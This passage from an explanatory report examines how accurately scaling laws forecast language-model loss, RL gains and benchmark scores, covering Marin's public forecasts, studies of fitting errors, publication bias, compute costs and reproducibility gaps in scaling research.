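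The scaling law was wrong, even though a lower loss than forecast benefits the model's users. If a tenth of the loss was reducible, an error of 1% would be about a tenth of the reducible loss, and the team could have reached the forecast loss with a little over half the compute. The error was at most 1% and may have been much smaller. Forecasting too high a loss can lead a developer to reject a training method that would have worked well, or to spend more than a target requires.

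The new forecast needed new small runs because the Delphi law didn't apply to the new recipe. Hall reports that the mixture-of-experts recipe was theoretically 6.7 times as fast as Delphi's. If reducible loss falls with compute as it does in the refit, a 6.7-fold speedup lowers that loss by about 29%. Reusing the dense Delphi law would have given an error roughly 15 times Delphi's. Delphi's success is therefore much stronger evidence about its own recipe than about forecasts for other recipes.

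Marin's next model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. It saw about 5,000 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 60 for the 129-billion-parameter model, so the two runs tested very different parts of the loss surface. Dial reports that both finished within 1% of their targets without any sudden jumps in loss. He warns against comparing the two models' losses, because Snowball's training text contained more code, which is easier to predict.

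### A forecast for a run that changes along the way

In August 2026, Marin started pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The run finished on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule with active parameters, it took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 25 times as much as the largest Delphi run. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the team used runs 300 times smaller to publicly predict the model's loss on Paloma, a benchmark of text from many sources.

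Open Athena described the prediction as a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. This is sensible, but it makes the forecast harder to check. Dial lists a mid-training update to the data mixture, a second phase of data and two increases in how much text the model reads at once. If the model does better than predicted, the final score can't separate the effect of these changes from an error in the scaling law. Only a worse score than predicted would clearly count against the law. A team can address this by keeping the original forecast and registering a new one with every major change, based on small runs that include the same change.

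All of these forecasts also assume that training stays stable. In tests on small models before the launch, the embedding matrix seemed to train normally with the fixed-size optimizer. The largest spike in its gradient was about 6 times the median at the original learning rate, but about 60 times at 1.2 times that rate and about 700 times at 1.4 times that rate. A curve fitted to final losses would give little warning of this, because the model trained without obvious trouble at the original setting. Marin stopped using that optimizer for the embedding matrix.

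Dial says that the record of stable training also influenced the design. That evidence would no longer have applied to a model that differed greatly from the two earlier mixture-of-experts models, so a large change had to offer a bigger advantage to be worth making. Developers who take more risks with their architecture will probably see larger forecast errors than Marin's.

### Typical errors across many model families

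Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas studied how accurate scaling laws usually are, which one project's successes don't show, in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024, presented at ICML 2025). They collected training losses for 485 published models from 40 families, including Pythia, OPT and OLMo, and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, using smaller models or shorter stretches of training to predict the losses of the largest models in each family.

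They suggest that an error of about 4% of the loss is roughly the best a researcher should expect, largely because of variation between seeds. They consider forecasts with errors of up to 20% still useful for some choices between training methods. These errors are big for a large modern run. At Delphi's scale, a forecast 4% too low misses by more than a third of the reducible loss, and one 20% too low falls below the irreducible loss. Many of the models in the collection are smaller and have more reducible loss left, so the same percentage error is a smaller share of it.

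Delphi's 0.2% error and the 4% from Choshen and colleagues were obtained under different conditions, so the gap doesn't mean that Marin's method is 20 times as good. Marin trained its small models specifically to predict a larger one and controlled the settings at every size. Choshen and colleagues had to use models that other developers had released and had usually trained for other purposes. Delphi shows what a purpose-built experiment can achieve, but Choshen and colleagues' results are a better guide to what to expect when fitting a law to existing models.

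For a new family, they recommend starting with about five models spread over a range of sizes. Models close to the target in size usually predict it best, but because results vary between seeds, several small models can be more useful than a single larger one. If a researcher can train only one model, they suggest taking the other coefficients from a family with a similar architecture. That may be good enough for a rough forecast, but it's risky when the new recipe changes the slope, as the move from LSTMs to transformers did.

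Five models are enough only if their settings are already good. When Lourie and colleagues searched for settings at random, they needed 256 configurations at each size before their law extrapolated accurately. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Choshen and colleagues started from models that other people had already tuned.

They also found that including losses from partway through training makes forecasts more accurate, as long as those from the first 10 billion tokens are left out. This seems to contradict Hoffmann and colleagues' finding about losses measured before the learning rate has decayed, but the goals differ. Intermediate losses help predict the loss of larger models in a particular family, even if each one is slightly too high. Measuring the data exponent β requires the loss a shorter run would have reached with its learning rate fully decayed. The 10-billion-token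 rule also suits large published models better than small experiments. It would have removed all of the best runs in Porian and colleagues' reproduction of OpenAI's recipe.

### Which forecasts reach the public

Developers have good reason to publish a forecast that succeeds, but when one fails they may blame a software fault, change the recipe and say nothing. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 20% chance of predicting a loss to within 0.2%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, and if only those who succeed publish, readers will think the method is far more reliable than it is.

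Marin's practice reduces this problem because the forecasts and training logs are public while the models train. The project also publishes experiments that didn't work. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* includes three tests of specialized data that found no major improvement over the control, and a trial of μP for scaling laws that concluded it wasn't worth using over the team's own rule of thumb. (People curate the list by hand, so it isn't a complete record either.)

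But selection can also happen before a forecast is made. Hall describes an earlier 32-billion-parameter Marin model whose hyperparameters the team more or less guessed. When its loss began to spike, the team had to change the architecture during training to rescue it. A scaling law would probably have predicted that run's loss poorly, but if nobody registers a forecast for such a run, it isn't counted as a failed forecast. Teams tend to make public forecasts once they trust their recipe, so the published forecasts tend to be for mature recipes.

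Marin's three completed forecasts are better evidence than one would be, especially since they cover dense and mixture-of-experts models and very different amounts of data per parameter. But they aren't independent tests, because the same team made them with related optimizers and much of the same software. A stronger test would be for another group to register its own forecast using Marin's recipe and a different dataset.

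Forecasts would also be more useful with an interval, because a single number such as 2.252 doesn't show whether a result of 2.23 would have surprised the team. The usual statistical intervals are unreliable because they assume that the formula is correct and that the errors follow a simple pattern. *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, finds that such intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when a law is extrapolated to larger compute budgets. Checking whether a better method works would take many large runs, because even intervals that contain the true loss only half the time would succeed on three forecasts in a row one time in eight.

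## Scaling fits for reinforcement learning and benchmark scores

Researchers have fitted scaling laws to benchmark scores and to the results of reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts problems, a program marks the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. These fits need different formulas from those used for loss, and their coefficients are harder to measure. They are useful because researchers can't tell from a forecast of a model's loss how many exam questions it will answer correctly or how much it will gain from RL.

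### Why the coefficients of a loss law don't carry over

Accuracy on a benchmark can't exceed 100%, and a model that guesses among four options gets 25% on average. Between these limits, a small change in loss can produce a large change in score. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if the model gets all 50 tokens right, and the tokens are independent. Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the loss by only 0.04 nats per token, but raises the success rate from 8% to 61%.

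RL is further removed from the loss law, because the model no longer predicts a fixed body of text. It trains on its own attempts, which change as it learns, and there is no established reason for the reward to follow a power law. Pretraining results already depend on the training recipe, and in RL the experimenter must also choose the reward, how attempts are grouped and compared, the length limit on answers, and how far the copy of the model that generates the attempts may lag behind the copy being updated.

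Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measure compute in hours on Nvidia GB200 chips rather than in FLOP. In a typical run, 64 of their 80 chips generated attempts and the other 16 updated the model. One of their best improvements was a schedule that left chips idle less often. GPU-hours reflect that gain, which a FLOP count would largely miss, but someone with other chips or software can't reuse a coefficient measured in GPU-hours.

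### A sigmoid with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on these experiments. They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Every 100 training steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

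R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B are unrelated to the Chinchilla formula's A and B.) Far beyond C_mid, the gap to the ceiling shrinks as C^(−B), so the sigmoid turns into a power law with a ceiling.

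An ordinary power law did badly on the longest run, in which the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. It gave a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. The comparison was slightly uneven because the search for the sigmoid's ceiling covered only values from 0.45 to 0.80, which excluded 1.0. But 0.645 is well inside that range, so the limits didn't determine the result.

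Most fits leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours. In most runs, that is about one pass through the training problems, during which the pass rate climbs quickly and almost in a straight line. Less stable recipes also tend to stall or jump around early. Khatri and colleagues chose the cut-off by trial, as a compromise between too much noise and too few points.

They report that including the early data made no difference to the longest run. This is a weak check because that run took about 13.5 GPU-hours per step, so its first 1,500 GPU-hours contain only about one evaluation. The cut-off matters more in the short runs used to compare methods. These lasted around 4,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 27 evaluations, of which about 17 remain after the cut. Three coefficients fitted to 17 points from a single run could be quite inaccurate.

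### Which choices moved the ceiling

In the short runs, several choices seemed to change the ceiling. Using 32-bit numbers in the last layer had the biggest measured effect, raising the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is sensitive to the mismatch. Two newer loss functions, CISPO and GSPO, gave a much higher ceiling than the widely used DAPO. Dropping problems on which every attempt got the same score also raised the ceiling, as did retiring problems the model had nearly mastered.

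Other choices mainly changed how quickly performance improved. The schedule with less idle time reached about the same ceiling sooner. Three ways of normalizing rewards gave similar curves, as did different numbers of attempts per problem when the total batch size stayed the same.

Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost all the differences in ceiling disappeared, with every version within 0.02 of the others, the margin of error they had estimated from three identical runs. Going back to the DAPO loss or to lower precision made little difference to the ceiling, although the DAPO version was slower.

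They explain that the components overlap. The precision fix helps most with loss functions that are prone to instability, and it mattered again on a larger mixture-of-experts model. This is plausible, but the short runs may also have given poor estimates of their ceilings. Either way, 0.52 and 0.61 describe one change to one starting recipe, which is not enough to expect the same gain of 0.09 elsewhere.

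Larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also gave higher ceilings. Small batches were ahead at first but fell behind later. Allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but gave a better final result. A developer who compared the options only early in training would have chosen the worse one in both cases.

### Predicting the second half of a run from the first

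The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and found that the rest of the run followed it closely. The fitted ceiling was 0.645 from the first half and 0.655 from the whole run. They also fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a run with Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, and used it to predict the run up to 45,000.

These are good forecasts, but they extrapolate by factors of only 2 and 2.8, compared with about 330 for Marin's forecast of pretraining loss. The longest run may also have had little left to gain after the halfway point. If its midpoint was at 10,000 GPU-hours, for example, the curve with B = 1.7 would reach 94% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The pass rate would then rise by less than 0.03 in the second half, and predicting no change would have been nearly as accurate.

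The formula also applies only to a fixed model and training set. It extrapolates a single run, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts large models from small ones. Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute that model used, so the coefficients depend on the model, but Khatri and colleagues leave a law describing that dependence to future work. An outside forecaster can use this method to predict the rest of a run if the developer publishes the first part and keeps the recipe unchanged, but not to predict the ceiling of the developer's next model.

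### When a straight line fits equally well

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a simpler formula in which the score rises by the same amount every time compute doubles, which gives a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, once on mathematics problems ("Math RL") and once on the same problems plus some coding ("Math-Code RL"). They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, then trained to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours.

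Over the first 200 steps, the sigmoid and the line fitted about equally well. Across ten combinations of run and benchmark, the average R² was 0.94 for the sigmoid and 0.93 for the line, and the line fitted better in three. After step 200, Math RL stayed closer to the line, while Math-Code RL levelled off and the sigmoid predicted it better on most benchmarks.

A made-up example shows why early data can't settle this. All three curves below describe a model that scores 30% before RL. The first is a sigmoid with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 100 steps and B = 1. The second is a sigmoid with a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint of 350 steps and B = 0.7. The third is a line that gains 5.2 points per doubling.

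| Training steps | Sigmoid, ceiling 60% | Sigmoid, ceiling 80% | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.0% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| 100 | 45.0% | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| 200 | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.2% |
| 400 | 54.0% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| 800 | 56.7% | 62.0% | 60.6% |
| 3,200 | 59.1% | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 12,800 | 59.8% | 76.3% | 81.4% |

From 50 to 200 steps, the curves never differ by more than half a point. A score near 50% on a test of 500 questions, with one attempt each, has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the test can't distinguish these curves. If compute doubles again, to 400 steps, the curves differ by at most 2.2 points, which is still too little to distinguish them reliably. By 3,200 steps, the first sigmoid is 12 points below the others.

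The same thing happens with the real coefficients. For Math RL on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the sigmoid predicts 36.0% at step 350 and the line predicts 38.2%. These predictions are close, so the longer run was a weak test of the two formulas. For Math-Code RL on the same problems, the predictions are 45.5% and 54.9%, so the extra 150 steps could distinguish between them.

Cheng and colleagues also derive both formulas from a simplified model in which RL shifts a language model's preferences among strategies it already has. But the derivation covers only a limited stretch of training, and the proofs assume a single training problem. They explain why either formula can fit a short run, without showing which one to extend. (The line must fail eventually. For Math RL on MATH500, it passes 100% after about 5,800 steps.)

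### Ceilings that the data didn't determine

Two of the ten sigmoid fits have a ceiling of exactly 1.000, or 100%. Cheng and colleagues fitted everything twice, measuring compute in GPU-hours and then in training steps. The table shows five of the ten combinations.

| Run and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, fit in GPU-hours | Ceiling, fit in steps | Midpoint in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
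| Math RL, MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% | 207 |
| Math RL, LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% | about 20,000 |
| Math-Code RL, LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% | 57 |
| Math-Code RL, AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% | 55 |
| Math RL, AIME 2025 | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% | 72 |

The ceilings of 100% come from the fitting procedure, which caps A at 1 because scores can't exceed 100%. When the best fit lies on that limit, an even higher value might fit the data better. The MATH500 fit suggests that the score hadn't begun to level off by step 200, but not that Math RL would eventually solve every problem.

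On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, the midpoint is 100 times as far out as the last fitted step. That early in a sigmoid, the formula reduces to:

R ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)·(C/C_mid)^B

A higher ceiling with a later midpoint then gives nearly the same curve as a lower ceiling with an earlier midpoint. For example, a ceiling of 65% with a midpoint of 4,700 steps stays within 0.1 points of the published curve from step 10 to step 200. Cheng and colleagues call this midpoint "weakly identified", and the ceiling is too.

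A fitted ceiling below 100% isn't necessarily reliable either. GPU-hours in these runs grew roughly as a power of the number of steps. If that relation were exact, switching between steps and GPU-hours would change B and C_mid but not the ceiling, A. Nine of the ten ceilings agree to within 3 points across the two units, but this is therefore weak evidence that they are reliable. Math-Code RL on LiveCodeBench is more informative, because a slight departure from that relation moved its ceiling by 10 points. For AIME 2024, one of the two fitted ceilings is below a score the model had already reached.

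A reader can check for these problems by comparing the midpoint with the range of the data, and the ceiling with the limits of the search. A ceiling of 0.80 would be a warning sign in Khatri and colleagues' fits because it is the top of their search range, but their reported ceilings are well below that.

Scaling fits also depend on what the score measures. Khatri and colleagues tested on problems like those in training. Cheng and colleagues also tested on other subjects, including coding and planning, where the forecasts were less reliable. A model can also improve on one measure while getting worse on another. Reinforcement learning on math raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved in one attempt from 16% to 33%, but the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 90% to 83%.

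### Benchmark forecasts in two steps

Developers also want to predict a new model's benchmark scores before pretraining it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a two-step method. Meta first used small models to relate training compute to the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which works like a loss on the answer alone. It then fitted a sigmoid relating this negative log-likelihood to accuracy. The final model used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of the small models.

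The second step also used the older Llama 2 models, because they had been trained with more compute and provided data at higher accuracy. They had a different tokenizer and different training text, so including them works only if the relationship between answer probability and accuracy is the same for both families. According to Meta, the forecast only slightly underestimated the final score. The published example is ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and one benchmark isn't enough to show how often the method works. The test is also easier if the final model gets nearly everything right, because the sigmoid is flat there and errors in the first step hardly affect the predicted score.

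Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that errors build up over the two steps. Their method, developed at Apple, predicts accuracy directly from compute:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A is again a fitted constant. The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. It fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over 12 benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 on a science quiz to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

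A more flexible formula had an average error of 2.5 points and was more accurate on six of the 12, so the choice of formula isn't settled. The fit also used only runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. This keeps out noise, but the method then can't predict when a model will first become able to do a task. It's most useful to a forecaster who has small models, trained with the same recipe, that can already do the task a little.

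The best formula can vary even between similar tests. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates the accuracy of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, over its training. On ARC Challenge, a curve based on loss was typically off by 13 points, while a substitute measure chosen for that benchmark was off by 2. On the easier version of the test, the loss curve was almost exact and the substitute measure was off by 5.

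### How many tasks scale predictably

Published examples of scaling fits tend to be the ones that worked. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and others. It counted a task as predictable if plotting its score against a simple transformation of the pretraining loss gave a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) were predictable. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a pattern, or had no trend.

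The 39% figure applies to one set of tasks and one type of formula. A task whose score follows a sigmoid counts as a failure, though a forecaster with data from the right part of the curve might predict it well. Some failures also depend on how the experimenters ran the test. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in another study, which gave the models more answer choices. In that study, BoolQ seemed to have no trend because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods might make more tasks predictable.

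Even so, an outsider who hasn't checked how a benchmark has scaled before shouldn't assume that a good loss forecast will give a good score forecast. Loss can mislead when models are trained on different text. In Gadre's data, which of two training datasets gave better results on a reading test at the same loss depended on whether the loss was measured on web text or code.

Loss is a better guide to ability when models are trained on the same text. But as Lourie and colleagues point out in their later work on small experiments, benchmark forecasts are affected by the tuning problems of the loss law and by those of every later training stage. For example, when Meta included the GSM8K training questions in a short final phase of pretraining for Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark rose by 24%, while the 405-billion-parameter model's score hardly improved. Extrapolating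 from small models trained this way would probably overestimate the large model's score.

### Fits across many public models

Outsiders can avoid training models by collecting the scores of ones already released. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), an early example, uses standard benchmark scores from many model families to predict more complex abilities. This method helps when developers don't say how much compute they used, but forecasters still have to predict a future model's standard scores.

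Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, model benchmark scores as a function of pretraining compute. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations with more than 2,000 new ones. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid for the 98th-percentile score at a given amount of compute. The curve describes what the best later training has achieved with that much compute, rather than what a typical developer gets. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimate is 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 56% on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) and 54% on MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems).

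To see whether these limits last, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models at or below the limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard, because the share can't be more than 2 points too high, and if it's 2 points too low, twice as many models beat the limit as intended. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a single fixed limit that ignored compute, so by this measure knowing the compute helps, but not dramatically.

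The limit for mathematics went out of date quickly. In a separate fit by model size, the best score to expect from a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period covered by the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecaster predicting next year's scores at a familiar amount of compute can therefore put some trust in the limits for knowledge tests, but much less in those for mathematics.

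The checks between periods covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both, so they tested whether the limits hold over time, not whether they extend to larger models. Forecasting a model with far more compute than any in the data would mean extending a sigmoid beyond its last points, and its ceiling may be as poorly measured as the ceilings in the RL fits.

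## What the studies cost and disclose, and who can make a trustworthy forecast

Measuring the coefficients of a small scaling law can cost as little as a few hundred dollars in computing time. Checking that the law still holds for the largest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Only a few companies can afford that, and they publish little about their measurements.

### What the runs cost

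The table below converts compute into hours on an Nvidia H100 chip running at 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about half its peak speed, so one H100-hour is 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. That speed is reasonable for large runs but optimistic for small models, which often leave much of the chip idle, so measured times are better where they exist. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from Freiburg and Jülich for comparing ways of measuring scaling laws, took about 3,500 hours on older A100 chips for every 100 language-model runs and involved at least 1,000 such runs.

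| Study | Runs | Total compute in FLOP (H100-hours) | Largest run in FLOP (H100-hours) | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, OpenAI | – | – | about 1.2 × 10^21 (660) | nothing |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, DeepMind | over 400 | about 5.6 × 10^23 (310,000) | at least 3 × 10^21 (1,700) | nothing |
| Porian and colleagues, tuned experiment | 16 | 1.54 × 10^20 (86) | 2.6 × 10^19 (14) | code, losses |
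| Porian and colleagues, sweep | 642 | 2.04 × 10^20 (113) | 5.9 × 10^18 (3) | code, losses |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | none | none | none | code, recovered losses |
| Li and colleagues | about 220 | about 7 × 10^20 (380) | 1.3 × 10^20 (70) | models, losses, code |
| *ScAn-Bench* | at least 1,000 | about 35,000 A100-hours | 2.9 × 10^20 (160) | code |
| Llama 3 scaling runs, Meta | at least 133 | – | 10^22 (5,600) | none of these runs |
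| Krajewski and colleagues, Apple | 130 | – | about 4 × 10^22 (22,000) | losses, benchmark scores |
| Delphi, Marin | – | – | 10^23 (56,000) | models, plot data, code, data pipelines |

Several of these numbers are estimates. DeepMind's total comes from Hägele and colleagues, and the Llama 3 count is the number of points Czech and colleagues recovered from Meta's figure. For OpenAI's largest run, we assumed that the 1.5-billion-parameter model finished its planned schedule. We calculated the row for Li and colleagues, who wrote the *(Mis)Fitting* survey, from their list of model sizes and training lengths, assuming three learning rates for each.

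Porian and colleagues' tuned experiment and the sweep used to tune it come to about 200 H100-hours, or $400 at the $2 an hour that Czech and colleagues assumed. Even if the small models ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the total would be only $4,000. Li and colleagues, at the University of Washington, did some of their training on GeForce RTX 2080 Ti cards, which Nvidia sells for gaming.

Delphi's largest run used about 10^23 FLOP and would cost about $110,000 for 56,000 H100-hours, which a well-funded nonprofit can afford. The largest training run known in 2025 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which Epoch AI estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 280 million H100-hours and would cost more than $500 million. Nobody will spend that just to check a forecast, but developers who train such models anyway can check one at no extra cost, and they decide whether to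 publish the result.

Marin describes the Delphi forecast as using 300 times less compute than the run it predicted. That is about right if only the largest single run in the fit is counted, but the grid contains several models at that budget. Five of them alone would lower the ratio to 67, though the forecast would still have used much less compute than the run.

Thorough studies of small models can also use a lot of compute. StepFun's hyperparameter sweep took nearly a million H800 GPU-hours, and Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments took more than 400,000 GB200 GPU-hours.

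### What the papers leave out

Li and colleagues checked 51 scaling papers for the details a reader would need to repeat the work. Of these, 45 included a fitted formula, but only 40 described the model training and only 28 described the curve fitting. Fifteen didn't explain how parameters or FLOP were counted, and differences in counting explain much of the disagreement between OpenAI's and DeepMind's results. Most papers didn't meaningfully validate their law, and most used only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

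Li and colleagues report that analysis code was available for 19 papers, out of 42 according to their text or 51 according to their summary table, so the share is either 45% or 37%. Only 17 papers came with scores or model checkpoints. Without scores, a refit like Epoch AI's requires recovering the numbers from a figure.

The survey's paper-by-paper list is more revealing than the totals. OpenAI's 2020 paper, the Chinchilla paper, DeepSeek's 2024 paper and Meta's Llama 3 report have probably influenced more large training runs than the rest of the list combined. None of the four came with training code, analysis code, checkpoints or scores for its scaling runs. (Meta did release the finished Llama 3 models.)

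Companies sometimes release this material. DeepMind released analysis code and scores for a 2022 study of mixture-of-experts models, and OpenAI released code and checkpoints for a 2024 study of sparse autoencoders, which are tools for examining a network's internal workings. Apple's release of the losses from its training runs is the best recent example, because it includes runs larger than most universities could afford.

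### Refits that changed the answer

Li and colleagues tested how much the missing details matter by fitting many scaling laws, changing one decision at a time. They used the Chinchilla runs that Epoch AI recovered, the tuned runs from Porian and colleagues, and runs of their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters.

The most worrying result is that the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters depended on which ratios were in the fitted runs. A law fitted only to runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter recommended fewer than 18 at large budgets, while one fitted only to runs with at least 22 recommended more than 22. A researcher who designs a grid around an expected ratio may therefore get a fit that confirms it.

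They also tried using one learning rate for every model size instead of the best rate for each, and the resulting laws differed dramatically. The best rate for their largest model gave the lowest fitting error, while the best rate for their smallest gave the closest match to DeepMind's law. A good fit or agreement with a famous result therefore doesn't show that the settings were right.

The starting point of the search also mattered. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a search that began from DeepMind's published coefficients ended almost exactly where it started, although a search from the full grid found a better fit. On Porian and colleagues' data, all but one of the starting methods gave very similar laws. On Li and colleagues' own data, the full grid gave the law furthest from DeepMind's.

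Li and colleagues take this as evidence that curve fitting is fragile, but some of the trouble may come from how they trained their models. Their shortest runs lasted 100 steps, half of them warmup, and they used a batch of about a million tokens at every model size, twice OpenAI's. Porian and colleagues' tuned batch for a 5-million-parameter model was about 41,000 tokens. The fits were steadier on the runs with tuned batch sizes, as one would expect if poor tuning was part of the problem, but the two sets of runs also differ in other ways.

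This makes one recommendation from Li and colleagues risky. They found that fits were less stable when they chose the best learning rate for each model, and they advise fixing the learning rate or setting it by a formula. They suspect that the learning rates they tried were too far apart, so each model missed its true optimum by a different amount. A formula based on model size is sensible, and Porian and colleagues used one. But a fixed rate can give a stable but wrong answer, as OpenAI's fixed settings did.

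Whenever Li and colleagues fitted OpenAI's formula, the optimal amount of training data came out as a single data point. They partly blame missing details in OpenAI's paper. However, the formula printed in the survey has both fractions upside down, with N/N_c and D/D_c where OpenAI has N_c/N and D_c/D. If loss falls with scale, the inverted formula puts the best use of a fixed budget at an extreme, with either almost no data or almost no model. If the same mistake is in their code, it would explain why they got a single data point.

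### What a checklist can catch

Li and colleagues propose a checklist of 24 questions about the formula, the training, the evaluation and the fit. Authors have to give the number and sizes of their models, say whether they left any parameters out of the count, and state how the settings change with scale. They also have to name the fitting algorithm and its starting points, list any dropped runs and explain how they judged whether the law was correct. In their sample answers, Li and colleagues admit that they judged correctness only by comparing their laws with published ones.

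The checklist would make studies easier to repeat, but it probably wouldn't have prevented either of the two famous errors. OpenAI's paper left out a lot about its fitting, but it did state the batch size, the 3,000 warmup steps and the excluded parameters. Readers had that information for four years before Porian and colleagues worked out how those choices affected the exponent, which took hundreds of training runs.

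DeepMind's paper does even better on the survey's questions about fitting. It names the algorithm, the loss function and the starting grid, and Li and colleagues record its fitting settings as reported. Few researchers would think to mention that their program averaged the penalties instead of adding them, but anyone reading the code could have noticed.

Conference checklists have the same limits. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to answer questions about reproducibility but doesn't require them to release code. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, for example, answers "Yes" on reproducibility and lists the sections that give the settings and fitted coefficients. This helps readers, but nobody has to rerun anything before the paper appears.

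*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) says that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who invented their results could complete even a very thorough checklist. It also cites a survey by Gundersen and Kjensmo of 400 papers from two AI conferences, in which no paper documented everything needed to reproduce the work. Honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than fabrication in scaling research, but a self-reported checklist is weak against those too, because authors can't report faults they haven't noticed.

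### The case that only a few organisations can do this

*AI/ML & Robotics*, by the investment firm Compound, claims that the people who can explain scaling laws beyond "bigger = better" "could likely fit in one building". This is an investor's opinion, unsupported by any count. Researchers make a narrower argument based on cost. *ScAn-Bench* calls direct tests of scaling methods "infeasible for many research labs". Li and colleagues also describe unreleased models and code as "making reproduction infeasible".

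The strongest evidence for this view comes from how large developers work. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size with the same general design. To test a change, the team trains models of several sizes with a fixed number of tokens per active parameter and compares the resulting curve with the current recipe's. If the change helps, the team adds it to the recipe, which becomes the baseline for the next test. Microsoft AI says the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute increases, so testing only small models isn't enough.

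Its ladder has eight sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, and most architecture tests use 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. Testing one candidate change on only the six smallest models, at 100 tokens per parameter, would take about 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 21,000 H100-hours, which is nearly 250 times the compute of Porian and colleagues' tuned experiment. A team that runs many such tests learns which settings fail at which sizes, and most of that knowledge never appears in a paper.

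Access to the training recipe matters as much as compute. Microsoft AI built its training data in-house, so nobody else can measure a scaling law for exactly that data. Its comparisons of designs also depend on its own hardware. In one test, a layout with mixture-of-experts layers throughout the network and a shared expert was slightly more efficient than the existing layout by FLOP count (1.03) but less efficient by training time (0.82). Microsoft AI rejected the new layout, but an outsider who counted only FLOP would have chosen it.

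Unpublished failures also give a company's own staff an advantage over readers, because only the staff know how many of its forecasts went wrong and can judge how far to trust the next one.

### What outsiders have managed

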